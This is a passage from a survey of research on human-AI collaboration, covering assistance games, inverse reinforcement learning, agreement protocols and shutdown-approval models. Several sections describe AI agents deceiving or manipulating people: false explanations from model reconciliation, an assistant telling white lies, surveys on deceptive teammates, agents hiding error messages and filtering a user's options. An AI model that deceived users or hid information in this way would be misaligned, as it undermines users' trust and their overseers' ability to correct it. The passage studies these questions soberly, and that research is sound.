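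Over three rounds, the robot does best by trying for both bottles every time, even though it knows that the first attempt will fail. It can expect 0 in the first round, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, because by then she has had two chances to learn. The total is 7.56, compared with 6.78 if it always goes for the nearer bottle and 6 if it stays idle. With only two rounds, trying for both bottles would yield 3.6, less than the 4 from staying idle.

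If the robot can tell whether she has learned, the best policy is easy to compute. Once she understands at least one row, the robot should stick with the best row she understands until the end. If it can't tell, it has to consider three possibilities for every row: not yet tried, tried but perhaps not understood, and understood. With ten possible robot actions, and so ten rows, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

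The researchers compared this robot with one that assumed that a person who learns anything learns the whole table. The second robot picks up the nearer bottle first, which yields 1 instead of 0, and then tries for both. It calculates that it will collect 8.56 objects. But if she learns only the row she has seen, the expected total is 4.6, because after the first round she still has no reason to empty the bottle.

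Sixty people from a university campus took part, each with one version of the robot. After each round, the experimenter asked some participants what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and entered into the robot's program whether they had learned. The robot that modeled people as learning one row at a time achieved a mean total 42 percent higher without these questions and 52 percent higher with them. The robot's model of how people learn had a statistically significant effect (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001), but whether the robot received information about what participants had learned made no significant difference.

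The participants' behaviour mostly fitted the explanation. Among those who worked with the second robot and were not questioned, six out of ten failed to empty the bottle in the second round. With the first robot, 73 percent had learned to empty it by then, fewer than the 90 percent assumed in the model, though all had by the third round. Some people emptied the bottle before they had any evidence that it mattered, because there was time.

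The experiment did not test whether a deliberate failure teaches people better than telling them would, because no version of the robot asked the participant to empty the bottle. If she had learned the whole row from a sentence before the first round, the model would predict a total of 12 instead of 7.56. Failing on purpose makes more sense where the robot can't easily explain itself or where people don't believe what it tells them. The advantage over the second robot also shrank in simulations with many rounds, because the simulated human eventually learned the payoffs in either case.

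### Instructions based on a false picture of the agent

A human who misjudges an agent may also give it instructions that leave out something important. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a person who asks a robot to water plants under heat lamps. She expects it to use a watering can and doesn't tell it to avoid the hose, because she doesn't know it can use one. The robot uses the hose and sprays the lamps, which shatter and set the greenhouse on fire.

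Sikes and colleagues propose changing the greenhouse. The models in the previous section used environment design to influence the human, whereas here it limits what the agent can bring about. The method compares the final state the human expects with the one the robot produces and counts the facts that are true in only one of them. If she expects "plants watered, lamps intact" and gets "plants watered, fire", the divergence is 2. Because she may have any of several plans in mind and the robot may choose any of several others, the method calculates the smallest and largest possible divergence. It then looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings both below chosen limits.

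Placing the watering can closer to the robot makes the safe plan more attractive, but the largest possible divergence stays at 2 because the robot could still fetch the hose. Removing the hose or covering the lamps would reduce that divergence to 0. The method is cautious because it counts every possible plan, so it may recommend removing a useful tool that the robot would hardly ever misuse.

Sikes and colleagues tested only how fast their method runs. On five standard sets of planning problems, it was about 1.5 to 5 times faster than trying every possible change. They created the human's false model by deleting five facts at random from the starting state, so the test doesn't show whether the method would prevent the misunderstandings real people have.

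In *Goal Alignment* (2023), Mechergui and Sreedharan reinterpret the user's instruction instead of changing the environment. In their example, a user asks a robot for tea and suggests that it climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves from the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can work out that she expects the plan to result in tea made from good leaves and a ladder beside the cupboard. If that result would satisfy her, her true goal must be among these facts. The robot can then ask about single facts, such as whether she would mind tea made from other leaves, and make its own plan to achieve the ones that matter to her.

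Asking the user "Is tea all you want?" would not help much. She didn't mention the quality of the leaves because she didn't foresee what the robot might do, and she wouldn't learn that from the question. The method depends on the robot having a good estimate of her beliefs about it, and on her caring only about the result.

### The objection from manipulation

An agent that can predict which facts will make its plan look right can also predict which falsehoods will do so. Model reconciliation originally allowed only corrections that agreed with the agent's own model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* cites later work in which researchers dropped this requirement and the same procedure produced false explanations. The formula for balancing plans and explanations even favours false explanations, because it counts corrections and one lie may replace several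 true ones. Kambhampati gives the example of a personal assistant that knows its user well and tells white lies to get the user to eat healthily.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, presented three thought experiments to 147 people recruited online. In these scenarios, two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake and can exchange only short messages.

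- One falsely reports that an area is clear, so that the other will search elsewhere without a long discussion.
- One takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages, and explains it by claiming that a single door is blocked, which is untrue.
- One lacks the key to a door, and blocks the other's path so that the other has to unlock it.

In one version a human misled a human, in another a robot misled a human, and in the third a human misled a robot. Participants were split over the false report, in much the same proportions in all three versions. They were more tolerant of the false explanation, and about 60 percent approved of it when the victim was a robot. Across all the answers, people judged a robot that misled a human almost exactly as they judged a human who did so.

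The survey also included a case in which a teammate explains a choice of route by saying that two parts of the building have no connection on one side. This explanation is true but simplified, and the teammate had not reasoned that way when choosing the route. In the version with two humans, more than half of respondents approved of the explanation and 15 percent objected. Support was stronger when a robot gave it.

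These answers are weak evidence of what people would accept in practice. The questions mentioned the benefit to the team in the same sentence as the deception, which makes approval more likely. The question about the blocked path referred to "untrue information", although nobody in that scenario says anything. Respondents were also judging a story about a rescue, which is different from learning that their own robot has lied to them.

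One reply to the objection is to require disclosure. The survey touched on this by asking whether participants would still approve if the teammate was likely to find out from a replay. Approval of the false explanation disappeared except when the teammate was a robot, and approval of blocking the path fell. Opinions on the false report hardly changed. A disclosure rule would therefore deter some deceptions that people accept while they stay hidden, but many people would still accept others even if disclosed.

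Another reply is to require consent, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati draw on medicine to discuss it. Doctors once had wide freedom to withhold the truth for a patient's good, but both doctors and patients now support this less. In the British case of Chester v Afshar (2004), a court held a surgeon responsible for failing to mention a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that she would have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati leave open whether a user could consent to being deceived by a machine.

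Consent is easier to imagine for omissions than for lies. The nurse could agree that the robot need not report every new ability, as long as it answers truthfully when she asks. If she agreed to occasional false explanations, she would have reason to doubt the true ones too, and the robot would be less able to correct her mistakes.

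## Formal models of an agent that does not know the human's goal or limits

An agent that doesn't know the human's goal has to work it out from what the human says and does, unlike the hospital robot, which knew that the nurse wanted the blood sample in the laboratory. The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. The agent assumes a rule for how people turn goals into behaviour, observes what the human does, and looks for a reward function that would produce that behaviour.

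*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to build a helper. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning and adopts her goal will want coffee for itself, when it should bring the coffee to her. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising her reward. The second problem, which is harder, is that the method assumes she acts as if the robot were not there. Someone who is making coffee efficiently won't stop to show a robot where the spare coffee is.

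Their alternative is now usually called an *assistance game*. It adds a set Θ of possible goals to the two-player decision process described earlier. The game starts with a goal θ drawn at random from a distribution that both partners know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both partners observe the whole state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ). (Partially observable assistance games drop the condition that both see the whole state.) Because they share the reward, the human gains from teaching and the robot gains from learning, although the reward function doesn't explicitly reward either.

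Finding the best pair of policies for two partners with private information is usually extremely hard. Here the only private information is the human's goal, θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the task to a problem with a single decision-maker and |S| × |Θ| hidden states, where |S| is the number of states of the world and |Θ| the number of possible goals. There is always a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for each goal. The reduction assumes that the partners can agree on their policies before the human learns her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic with real people.

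### Teaching, asking and waiting

In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

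| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, and the robot would overestimate how much she prefers them. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 later. This choice is best for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Because θ falls in that range only 11 percent of the time, teaching raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

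Teaching matters more when the robot has more to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that watches a demonstrator move around a grid and later has to collect rewards there itself. An expert demonstrator goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who takes the robot's learning into account also visits other valuable spots. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that watched this second demonstrator did significantly better. Robots learned best when they expected the human to be fairly rational but not perfect, since many goals lead to the same perfect path. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports that deliberate signalling outperformed standard inverse reinforcement learning in a cooking task where the human can't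 finish the recipe alone.

Asking is worthwhile in an assistance game if the answer is likely to improve the robot's later choices by more than the penalty for asking. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, found that agents can learn to ask without being programmed to. They trained two agents together to collect one of two classes of object on a grid, and told only the first agent which class. With a penalty of 0.4 for each step the first agent took, it scored 1.2 alone and 3.6 with the assistant. A pair whose assistant knew the class from the start scored 4.0. The first agent moved just enough to reveal the class, and the assistant collected most of the objects. In other versions of the task, the assistant, which could communicate only by moving, learned to seek information and ask questions. People who replaced the first agent also scored significantly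 higher with the assistant than alone, but that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of communication from that of a second collector.

A robot can also wait for the human's approval. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a version of the assistance game in which the robot can act immediately, do nothing, or propose its plan to the human, who either allows it or switches the robot off. Suppose a booking agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to a flight being worth +10 to the traveller and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Booking immediately has an expected value of 1. If the traveller always decides correctly, waiting for her approval has an expected value of 7, because she blocks the booking if the flight is worth −20.

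If she makes mistakes, the value of waiting depends on how sure the agent is. With the probabilities above, the agent should wait if she errs less than 46 percent of the time. If it is 99 percent sure that the flight is good, it should wait only if she errs less than about 2 percent of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot always stays under the supervision of a fully rational human, but stays under that of a fallible human only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. An agent that computes a single best guess of her goal has no reason to consult her.

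### The wrong cupboard

The agent's uncertainty is useful only if its model of the human is about right. Suppose a woman in a kitchen wants either plates or mugs, and her robot considers both equally likely. The plates are in the left cupboard, as always, but someone recently moved the mugs from there to the right cupboard. She walks to the left cupboard.

The robot assumes she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, and that walking to the correct cupboard has value 1 and walking to the other has value 0. If she wants plates, she goes left with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If she wants mugs and knows about the move, she goes left with probability 0.12. If she goes left, a robot that assumes she knows about the move therefore assigns a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88 to her wanting plates.

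Another robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she hasn't heard about the move. A person who wants mugs goes left with probability 0.88 if she hasn't heard and 0.12 if she has, which averages to 0.5. After seeing her go left, this robot assigns a probability of 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.5) = 0.64 to her wanting plates.

The robot gets a reward of +1 for fetching the right item, −1 for fetching the wrong one and −0.3 for asking her. If it asks and she answers truthfully, it fetches the right item, so its total reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

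| The robot assumes | Belief in plates | Expected value of fetching plates | Value of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows about the move | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Fetch plates |
| Even odds that she doesn't know | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.70 | Ask |

If the even odds are right, the first robot expects 0.76 but gets 0.28 on average, which is 0.42 less than it would get by asking. If she does know about the move, the second robot's unnecessary question loses only 0.06. Even a slight doubt about whether she knows makes asking the better choice. Fetching is better only if the robot is at least 85 percent sure of plates, and its belief falls below that level once it assigns more than about a 5 percent chance to her not knowing.

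If the robots assume that she is more rational (a higher β), the first robot's belief approaches certainty, but the second robot's never exceeds two thirds, because a perfectly rational person with an outdated belief about the mugs also goes left. Watching her a little longer might help. If she opens the left cupboard, looks puzzled and closes it, she probably wants mugs. Waiting is better than asking if it reveals her goal equally well and carries a penalty of less than 0.3.

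The second robot uses a general rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(actions | goal, belief)

Here the probability that she wants mugs and doesn't know about the move is 0.32, and the probability that she wants mugs and does know is 0.04. So if she answers "mugs", the robot should also tell her where they are. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a version of this rule for beliefs that change over time, but then simplifies it by assuming that the observed person's beliefs are true, as the first robot does.

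### Learning beliefs and goals from the same behaviour

The kitchen example assumed the even odds. If the robot had to infer both what she wants and what she believes from her behaviour alone, it would face the same ambiguity as with the driver, who may exaggerate the risk of accidents or may mind them more. Watching her walk to the left cupboard more times would not resolve it if she never looked inside.

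Reddy and colleagues avoid this problem by learning in two stages. They first infer a person's beliefs about physics from tasks with known goals, then use those beliefs to infer her goals in new tasks. They tested this in a simulated grid world where the user was wrong about what her actions did. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the user knows the real rules, learned the wrong rewards. The same algorithm learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs instead. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

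The beliefs the method learned from real players were plausible. People crashed in Lunar Lander as though they underestimated gravity, and the learned model had a slower game speed, which makes forces smaller. Players' agreement, on a seven-point scale, that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 without assistance to 5.25 with it. Reddy and colleagues tested only in simulation whether the method can infer a person's unknown reward function. The physics models for the continuous tasks had at most seven adjustable numbers, far fewer than a model of a person's beliefs about a kitchen or an airline would need.

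The two-stage method needs tasks in which the agent already knows the goal. In the kitchen example, someone could ask the woman to fetch a mug and see where she goes. But she would then find out about the move, and the agent would have to update its estimate of what she believes.

### How much error a goal-learning agent can tolerate

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, and if the model is too wrong, the agent learns the wrong goal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much error is tolerable for an agent with unlimited data. They ask whether the learned reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

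The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error, whereas the Boltzmann model finds the right best policies for any human who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. To get the whole ranking right, the model requires the human to be Boltzmann-rational, but the agent may have the wrong β. If she picks plates 88 percent of the time, an agent that assumes β = 4 instead of 2 infers that she cares half as much as she does, but still ranks plates first. This is consistent with the earlier point about accidental clicks, because β determines how much the agent infers from a single click, while with unlimited data the frequencies show which choice is more common.

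None of the common models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that if the errors were small, the learned goal would still be similar to the true one. They tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1. They found that however small the error, the learned reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, a distance at which two reward functions have almost nothing in common.

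A small error in the discount factor can matter so much because very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose we start with any reward function, give every state s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the human's reward each time she moves from state s to state s′. At the discount factor γ, the additions cancel out over time except for a constant that depends on where she starts, so her best behaviour doesn't change. At a slightly different discount factor γ′, a remainder of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) is left at every step. If γ is 0.95, γ′ is 0.94 and Φ is 1,000 in some state, each arrival there leaves a remainder of 10, which is much larger than the original rewards if those lie between 0 and 1.

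The result for transition probabilities covers false beliefs like the one in the kitchen. To interpret the human's behaviour, the agent needs the probabilities she plans with, which reflect how she thinks the world works. If it uses a different set, it has the wrong transition probabilities, even if that set describes the world accurately.

Skalse and Abate also found that small errors in the observed behaviour can have large effects. Someone who barely prefers plates and someone who barely prefers mugs each choose almost at random, so a slight miscount can reverse the inferred preference, but this mistake hardly matters to either person. The distance between two reward functions depends only on how differently they rank policies, not on the size of the rewards, so a large distance doesn't always mean a large loss.

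These are also worst-case results. They show that an agent can't be sure it has learned approximately the right goal, but not how often it goes badly wrong. An agent may do better if it can rule out reward functions with huge hidden additions. For example, if it knows that the human is rewarded for only one particular transition, her discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But the true reward function must be among those the agent still considers. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining observed behaviour with other kinds of data and designing agents that allow for errors in the learned reward function.

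Forcing people to choose can create further errors. Benavoli and colleagues point out that companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting people say that the answers are not comparable. Someone who can't rank two answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. This looks irrational to the agent, even though the inconsistency comes from the forced choice.

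### Limits on what either partner can do

Either partner may have limits as well as goals, and these limits also affect teaching. In *learner-aware teaching*, which Tschiatschek and colleagues studied in 2019, the learner has its own preferences and limits, which the teacher must allow for when choosing demonstrations.

Suppose a nurse shows a wheeled robot how to deliver medicine. A delivery to the upstairs ward is worth 10 and one to the ground-floor ward is worth 6. If she demonstrates the upstairs delivery by taking the stairs, the robot can copy her only as far as the bottom step, and a delivery that stops there is worth nothing, so she does better to demonstrate the ground-floor delivery. If the robot is merely set to prefer short routes to save battery, she may be able to show it that a distant delivery is worth the trip, but no demonstration will enable it to climb stairs. If she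 overlooks that it can use the lift, though, she will needlessly teach it the less valuable delivery.

An agent may also have to infer a human's limits from what she never does. For example, the booking agent may not know whether its user's employer refunds fares above \$700. It estimates that a non-stop flight at \$940 is worth two units more to her than a one-stop flight at \$640, and it initially gives a 10 percent chance to a \$700 limit, which would rule out the non-stop. With β = 1, someone without the limit would pick the one-stop 12 percent of the time, whereas someone with the limit always would. If she picks the one-stop once, the probability of a limit rises to 48 percent. After two such choices it is 89 percent, and after three it is over 98 percent. A single booking at \$940 would rule out the limit, just as a move through an opening in Chen and colleagues' maze showed that there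 was no wall.

Even after three choices, the agent knows only that the limit probably lies between \$640 and \$940. The inference also depends on its estimate of how much she values time. If she would rather save \$300 than four hours, she will choose the cheaper flight each time even without a limit. To distinguish these explanations, the agent could look at choices where the more expensive flight saves much more time. If she only prefers to save money, she should choose that flight once it saves enough time, but a limit would still rule it out. The agent could also ask whether she has a maximum fare, which a traveller who forgot to mention the \$700 rule can easily answer.

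Once the agent knows the limit, it has to represent it correctly. If it applies a five-unit penalty to fares above \$700, it will still book a flight over the limit that is otherwise six units better. Benavoli and colleagues discuss *lexicographic* utilities, in which one consideration has absolute priority over another, as the first letter of a word does in a dictionary. With such a utility, the agent would first discard every fare above the limit, then compare the remaining flights on price and comfort. Benavoli and colleagues apply the idea to shutdown instructions, which they want to take priority over any task. Absolute priority is harder to apply under uncertainty. If even a tiny chance of exceeding \$700 outweighs every other benefit, the agent may refuse any flight whose final price could still change.

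### Reading a deliberate choice

Two papers from 2026 address how hard it is to compute good policies for assistance games. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games in which the human can reveal her goal completely with one well-chosen action. They call a human *pedagogic* if she chooses actions to inform the robot, and a robot *pragmatic* if it interprets her actions as deliberate signals.

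Their example is a tower of toy blocks. Two blocks already stand on top of each other, the human adds a third and the robot adds the last. If she wants one shape, her block has to go at the side. If she wants an L, she can place it at the side or on top, and the robot supplies the other. An ordinary goal-inferring robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Suppose it starts with a 25 percent belief in the first shape. If she places her block at the side, its belief rises to

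2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

so it builds the L. If she places the block on top, it builds the L as well. However rational it thinks she is, she has no way to get the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*.

Their remedy is one round of best responses. A human who wants the L and knows how the ordinary robot reasons will put her block on top, since that removes all doubt about her goal. A pragmatic robot expects this, so it interprets a block at the side as a request for the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for games they call action-separable, this single round yields an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. The proof assumes that the robot's list of possible goals includes the real one and that both partners know the initial probabilities.

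How well the pragmatic robot does also depends on whether the human chooses her actions to inform it. A person who wants the L and doesn't think about the robot will put her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. If there is a 25 percent chance that a person wants the first shape, the pragmatic robot builds the right shape 62.5 percent of the time for people who don't think about the robot and every time for people who signal deliberately. The ordinary robot always builds the L, so it is right 75 percent of the time with either group. In this example, then, the pragmatic robot does better only if more than a third of people signal deliberately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this objection by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives the human more control over the outcome even if its model of her is inaccurate. This is true in that she can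 get either shape once she knows how to signal for it, but an untrained user may not know how.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

Trained agents such as AssistanceZero can perform well in larger assistance games, but without a guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for partners who play many rounds. In each round, the human sees her current goal and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both learn how much reward they received. They start without a common language, so they must work out which human action should stand for which request while every action also affects the reward.

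With five goals and five possible actions for each partner, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that avoid checking them all. The human's algorithm plans for both partners from her past goals but seldom changes the plan, which gives the assistant time to adapt. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows at most roughly as T^(3/4). Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 cuts the bound on the shortfall per round about threefold. If the partners start with a shared codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, and the same increase in rounds cuts the bound about tenfold.

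Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 percent of the best joint result in every game unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A particular pair may still do much better, because the 63 percent guarantee covers the worst case. The guarantee is also stronger in one respect than that of Radanovic and colleagues, because it is measured against the best that both partners could have done together, whereas theirs took the human's behaviour as given.

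But the guarantee holds only if the human follows the algorithm written for her, and few people would recalculate a joint plan after every request. The assistant also has to learn the true reward after each round, whereas a booking agent may never find out that the traveller couldn't claim her fare back. Finally, the human's goals may change over time, but their sequence has to be fixed before the first round, so they can't change in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits to what the pair can learn without that condition. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a traveller who starts to want direct flights because her agent keeps recommending them.

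## Formal models of partners who see different things

In most of the assistance games above, both partners saw the whole state of the world and only the human's goal was private. A doctor and a diagnostic model, by contrast, share the goal of a correct diagnosis but have different information. The model was trained on data from far more patients than any doctor will meet, while the doctor notices things that are hard to encode as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Neither can make much use of the other's raw inputs, so several research groups have asked how much two partners can achieve by exchanging only their conclusions.

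### Agreement by conversation

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two partners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and start from the same *prior*, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, must have equal estimates of an event if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both partners know the two estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on. If the doctor stays at 80 percent although she knows that the model's estimate is 40 percent, she is ignoring that its estimate reflects evidence she hasn't seen.

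Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that partners can reach this point by taking turns stating their estimates, if the number of possible states is finite. In 2005 Aaronson put a limit on the number of turns they need to come close. But a doctor and a model are unlikely to share a correct prior, and the exact calculations can be too hard even for a computer. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect reasoning with *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain.

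In their protocol, each day brings a new case with an unknown outcome between 0 and 1. The model makes a prediction from its data. The human looks at her own data and replies with a prediction, the model revises its prediction, and they continue until two successive predictions differ by at most a chosen amount ε. Both then receive the true outcome.

Each partner's predictions have to be calibrated given the other's last message. For example, across all the days when the doctor answered a prediction of 0.7 with 0.9 in the second round, the average outcome should be 0.9. The same should hold for every other round and pair of predictions. A perfect Bayesian would be right on average given the whole conversation, but this condition requires this only given the last two messages, which makes it easy enough for a learning algorithm to meet. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any predictive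 model into one that approximately satisfies the condition, whoever it talks to.

Suppose the model predicts a 0.7 chance of disease for each of 100 patients. The doctor examines them and raises the prediction to 0.9 for 50 of them and lowers it to 0.5 for the rest. If she is calibrated, 45 patients in the first group and 25 in the second have the disease. The mean squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.17. This drop of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the amount by which she changed each prediction.

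The same relation holds for every calibrated revision, and it explains why the conversation has to end. If the partners still differ by more than ε on more than a share δ of the days, the next revision removes at least ε²δ from the mean squared error. The error can't be above 1 at the start or fall below 0, so after at most

1/(ε²δ)

rounds they agree on all but a share δ of the days, provided there are enough days. With ε and δ both at 0.1, this limit is 1,000 rounds. No doctor would talk to a model for that long, but it is a worst case. In the example, the error is only 0.21 at the start, so the same argument gives a limit of 210.

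The partners can exchange recommended treatments instead of numbers. They agree when each predicts that the other's recommendation is within ε of the best one. The limit then falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds for the same values of ε and δ, however many possible outcomes there are. But the model has to know how the human values each treatment and outcome, which can be hard to learn.

The human's calibration is much less certain. Suppose the doctor gives the same answers as before, but 35 of the 50 patients in each group have the disease. Her revision then raises the error from 0.21 to 0.25. The algorithm can ensure that the model is calibrated, but the guarantee requires both partners to be. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming nothing about how the human updates. Both partners propose sets of candidate answers over several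 rounds, and the algorithm controls only the AI's sets. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also works with sets of answers. It aims for a joint set that recovers correct answers the human missed without losing correct ones she already had, and notes that such a set is hard to derive from beliefs on which two partners have converged.

### Agreeing without learning anything

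Suppose a human and an agent each see a different fair coin, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0, and they have to predict the average of the two. An agent that sees heads predicts 0.75, and one that sees tails predicts 0.25. The human can therefore tell from the agent's prediction which side it saw, and can work out the exact average after a single message.

Now suppose the outcome is the exclusive-or of the coins, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Whatever each partner sees, the chance that the other coin differs is one half, so both predict 0.5. They agree at once and are perfectly calibrated, yet neither has learned anything about the outcome. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have known it.

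Most combinations of evidence are less awkward than this. For example, a patient may react badly only to two drugs taken together, and the doctor may have information about one drug while the model has information about the other. If each drug is independently present half the time, the chance of a reaction is 25 percent at first. A partner who finds their drug present raises the estimate to 50 percent, and one who finds it absent lowers it to zero, so the other partner can tell from the new estimate whether the drug was present.

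Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give a condition under which agreement also pools the partners' information. They compare three classes of prediction rules: those that use only the human's evidence, those that use only the agent's, and those that use both. The condition is that whenever some joint rule predicts better than a constant guess, at least one partner has a rule of their own that also does, even if only slightly. The exclusive-or fails this condition because the joint rule is perfect but neither partner alone can beat 0.5.

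The condition works together with a stronger requirement on the partners. Among days with the same last two predictions, no rule in a partner's own class should have predicted better than that partner did. If a joint rule could improve the predictions on which the partners agree, then by the condition one partner could improve them alone, which the requirement rules out. The final predictions are therefore almost as accurate, on average over many days, as those of the best joint rule, even though the partners never show each other their evidence.

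Linear rules, which add up weighted pieces of evidence, meet the condition. But the partners are only guaranteed to do as well as the best joint rule in the class, which may itself predict poorly. For the exclusive-or, the best linear rule that uses both coins also predicts 0.5 every time, so the partners match it and still know nothing about the outcome. Collina and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary for their approach, because for any classes of rules that fail it, there are cases in which neither partner can improve alone but the two would do better together. They also show that a single exchange is not always enough, because combining the partners' initial predictions can be less accurate than pooling their evidence, even where the best rules are linear.

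### Probabilities and recommendations

Recommendations are easier for people to give than probabilities, but they can hide the information that a partner needs. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, demonstrate this with two AI agents who must decide between yes and no. In one version there are three bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the chance that "yes" is correct is

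0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Agent A sees b₁ and b₃, and agent B sees b₂. Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Then the true chance is 0.45, and the best answer is "no".

| Round | Speaker | If they exchange probabilities | If they exchange recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.70 | Yes |
| 2 | B | 0.55 | Yes |
| 3 | A | 0.45, so "no" | Yes |

B can tell from 0.70 that b₁ is +1, and A can tell from 0.55 that b₂ is −1. If the agents exchange recommendations instead, B's "yes" doesn't help A, because B would also have recommended "yes" if b₂ had been +1. The agents then settle on an answer that their combined evidence contradicts, which happens for a quarter of all combinations of bits.

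Distorted probabilities lose this advantage. Shi and colleagues model two known faults of language models, misjudged confidence and a tendency to side with the previous speaker. Suppose A reports 0.70 and B's own estimate is 0.55. B halves its estimate's distance from 0.5 and adds the full distance of A's, so it reports 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.725. A expects either 0.55 or 0.85, and 0.725 is closer to 0.85, so A draws the wrong conclusion about b₂. In records of past conversations, however, "yes" would be correct 55 percent of the time when A reported 0.70 and B replied 0.725. A correction learned from such records restores the lost information.

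In a test of this idea, two agents saw different views of one maze and had to find the right move together. When language models wrote their probabilities as text, they often did no better than when they only named a move. The learned correction consistently improved the tested models' decisions. The experiment included no people, so it doesn't show whether a human would use the corrected probabilities well.

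### An agent that hides information to help

In the models so far, the agent only reports its beliefs, but an agent that acts in the world can also change what the human sees. Emmons and colleagues use partially observable assistance games to ask whether an agent that fully shares the human's goal would ever show her less than it could.

An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would have given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if she could reproduce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state.

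An agent with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human sees if the human responds optimally. For example, an agent tries to install a software package on a remote machine that keeps no logs, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the package is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it, and the pair gets 0. If the agent switches logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the pair gets 0.5 on average. The best agent therefore switches logging on, even though the log reveals its failures. Lang and colleagues found in 2024 that training an agent on people's ratings can instead reward it for hiding error messages.

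When the agent knows something the human doesn't, it may have a reason to interfere. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. The agent knows which versions work with her other software, but it can influence her choice only by removing entries from the list. If the list has six versions and two of them work, she has a one in three chance of picking a working one. If the agent removes the other four, she always succeeds, even though she assumes the list is complete.

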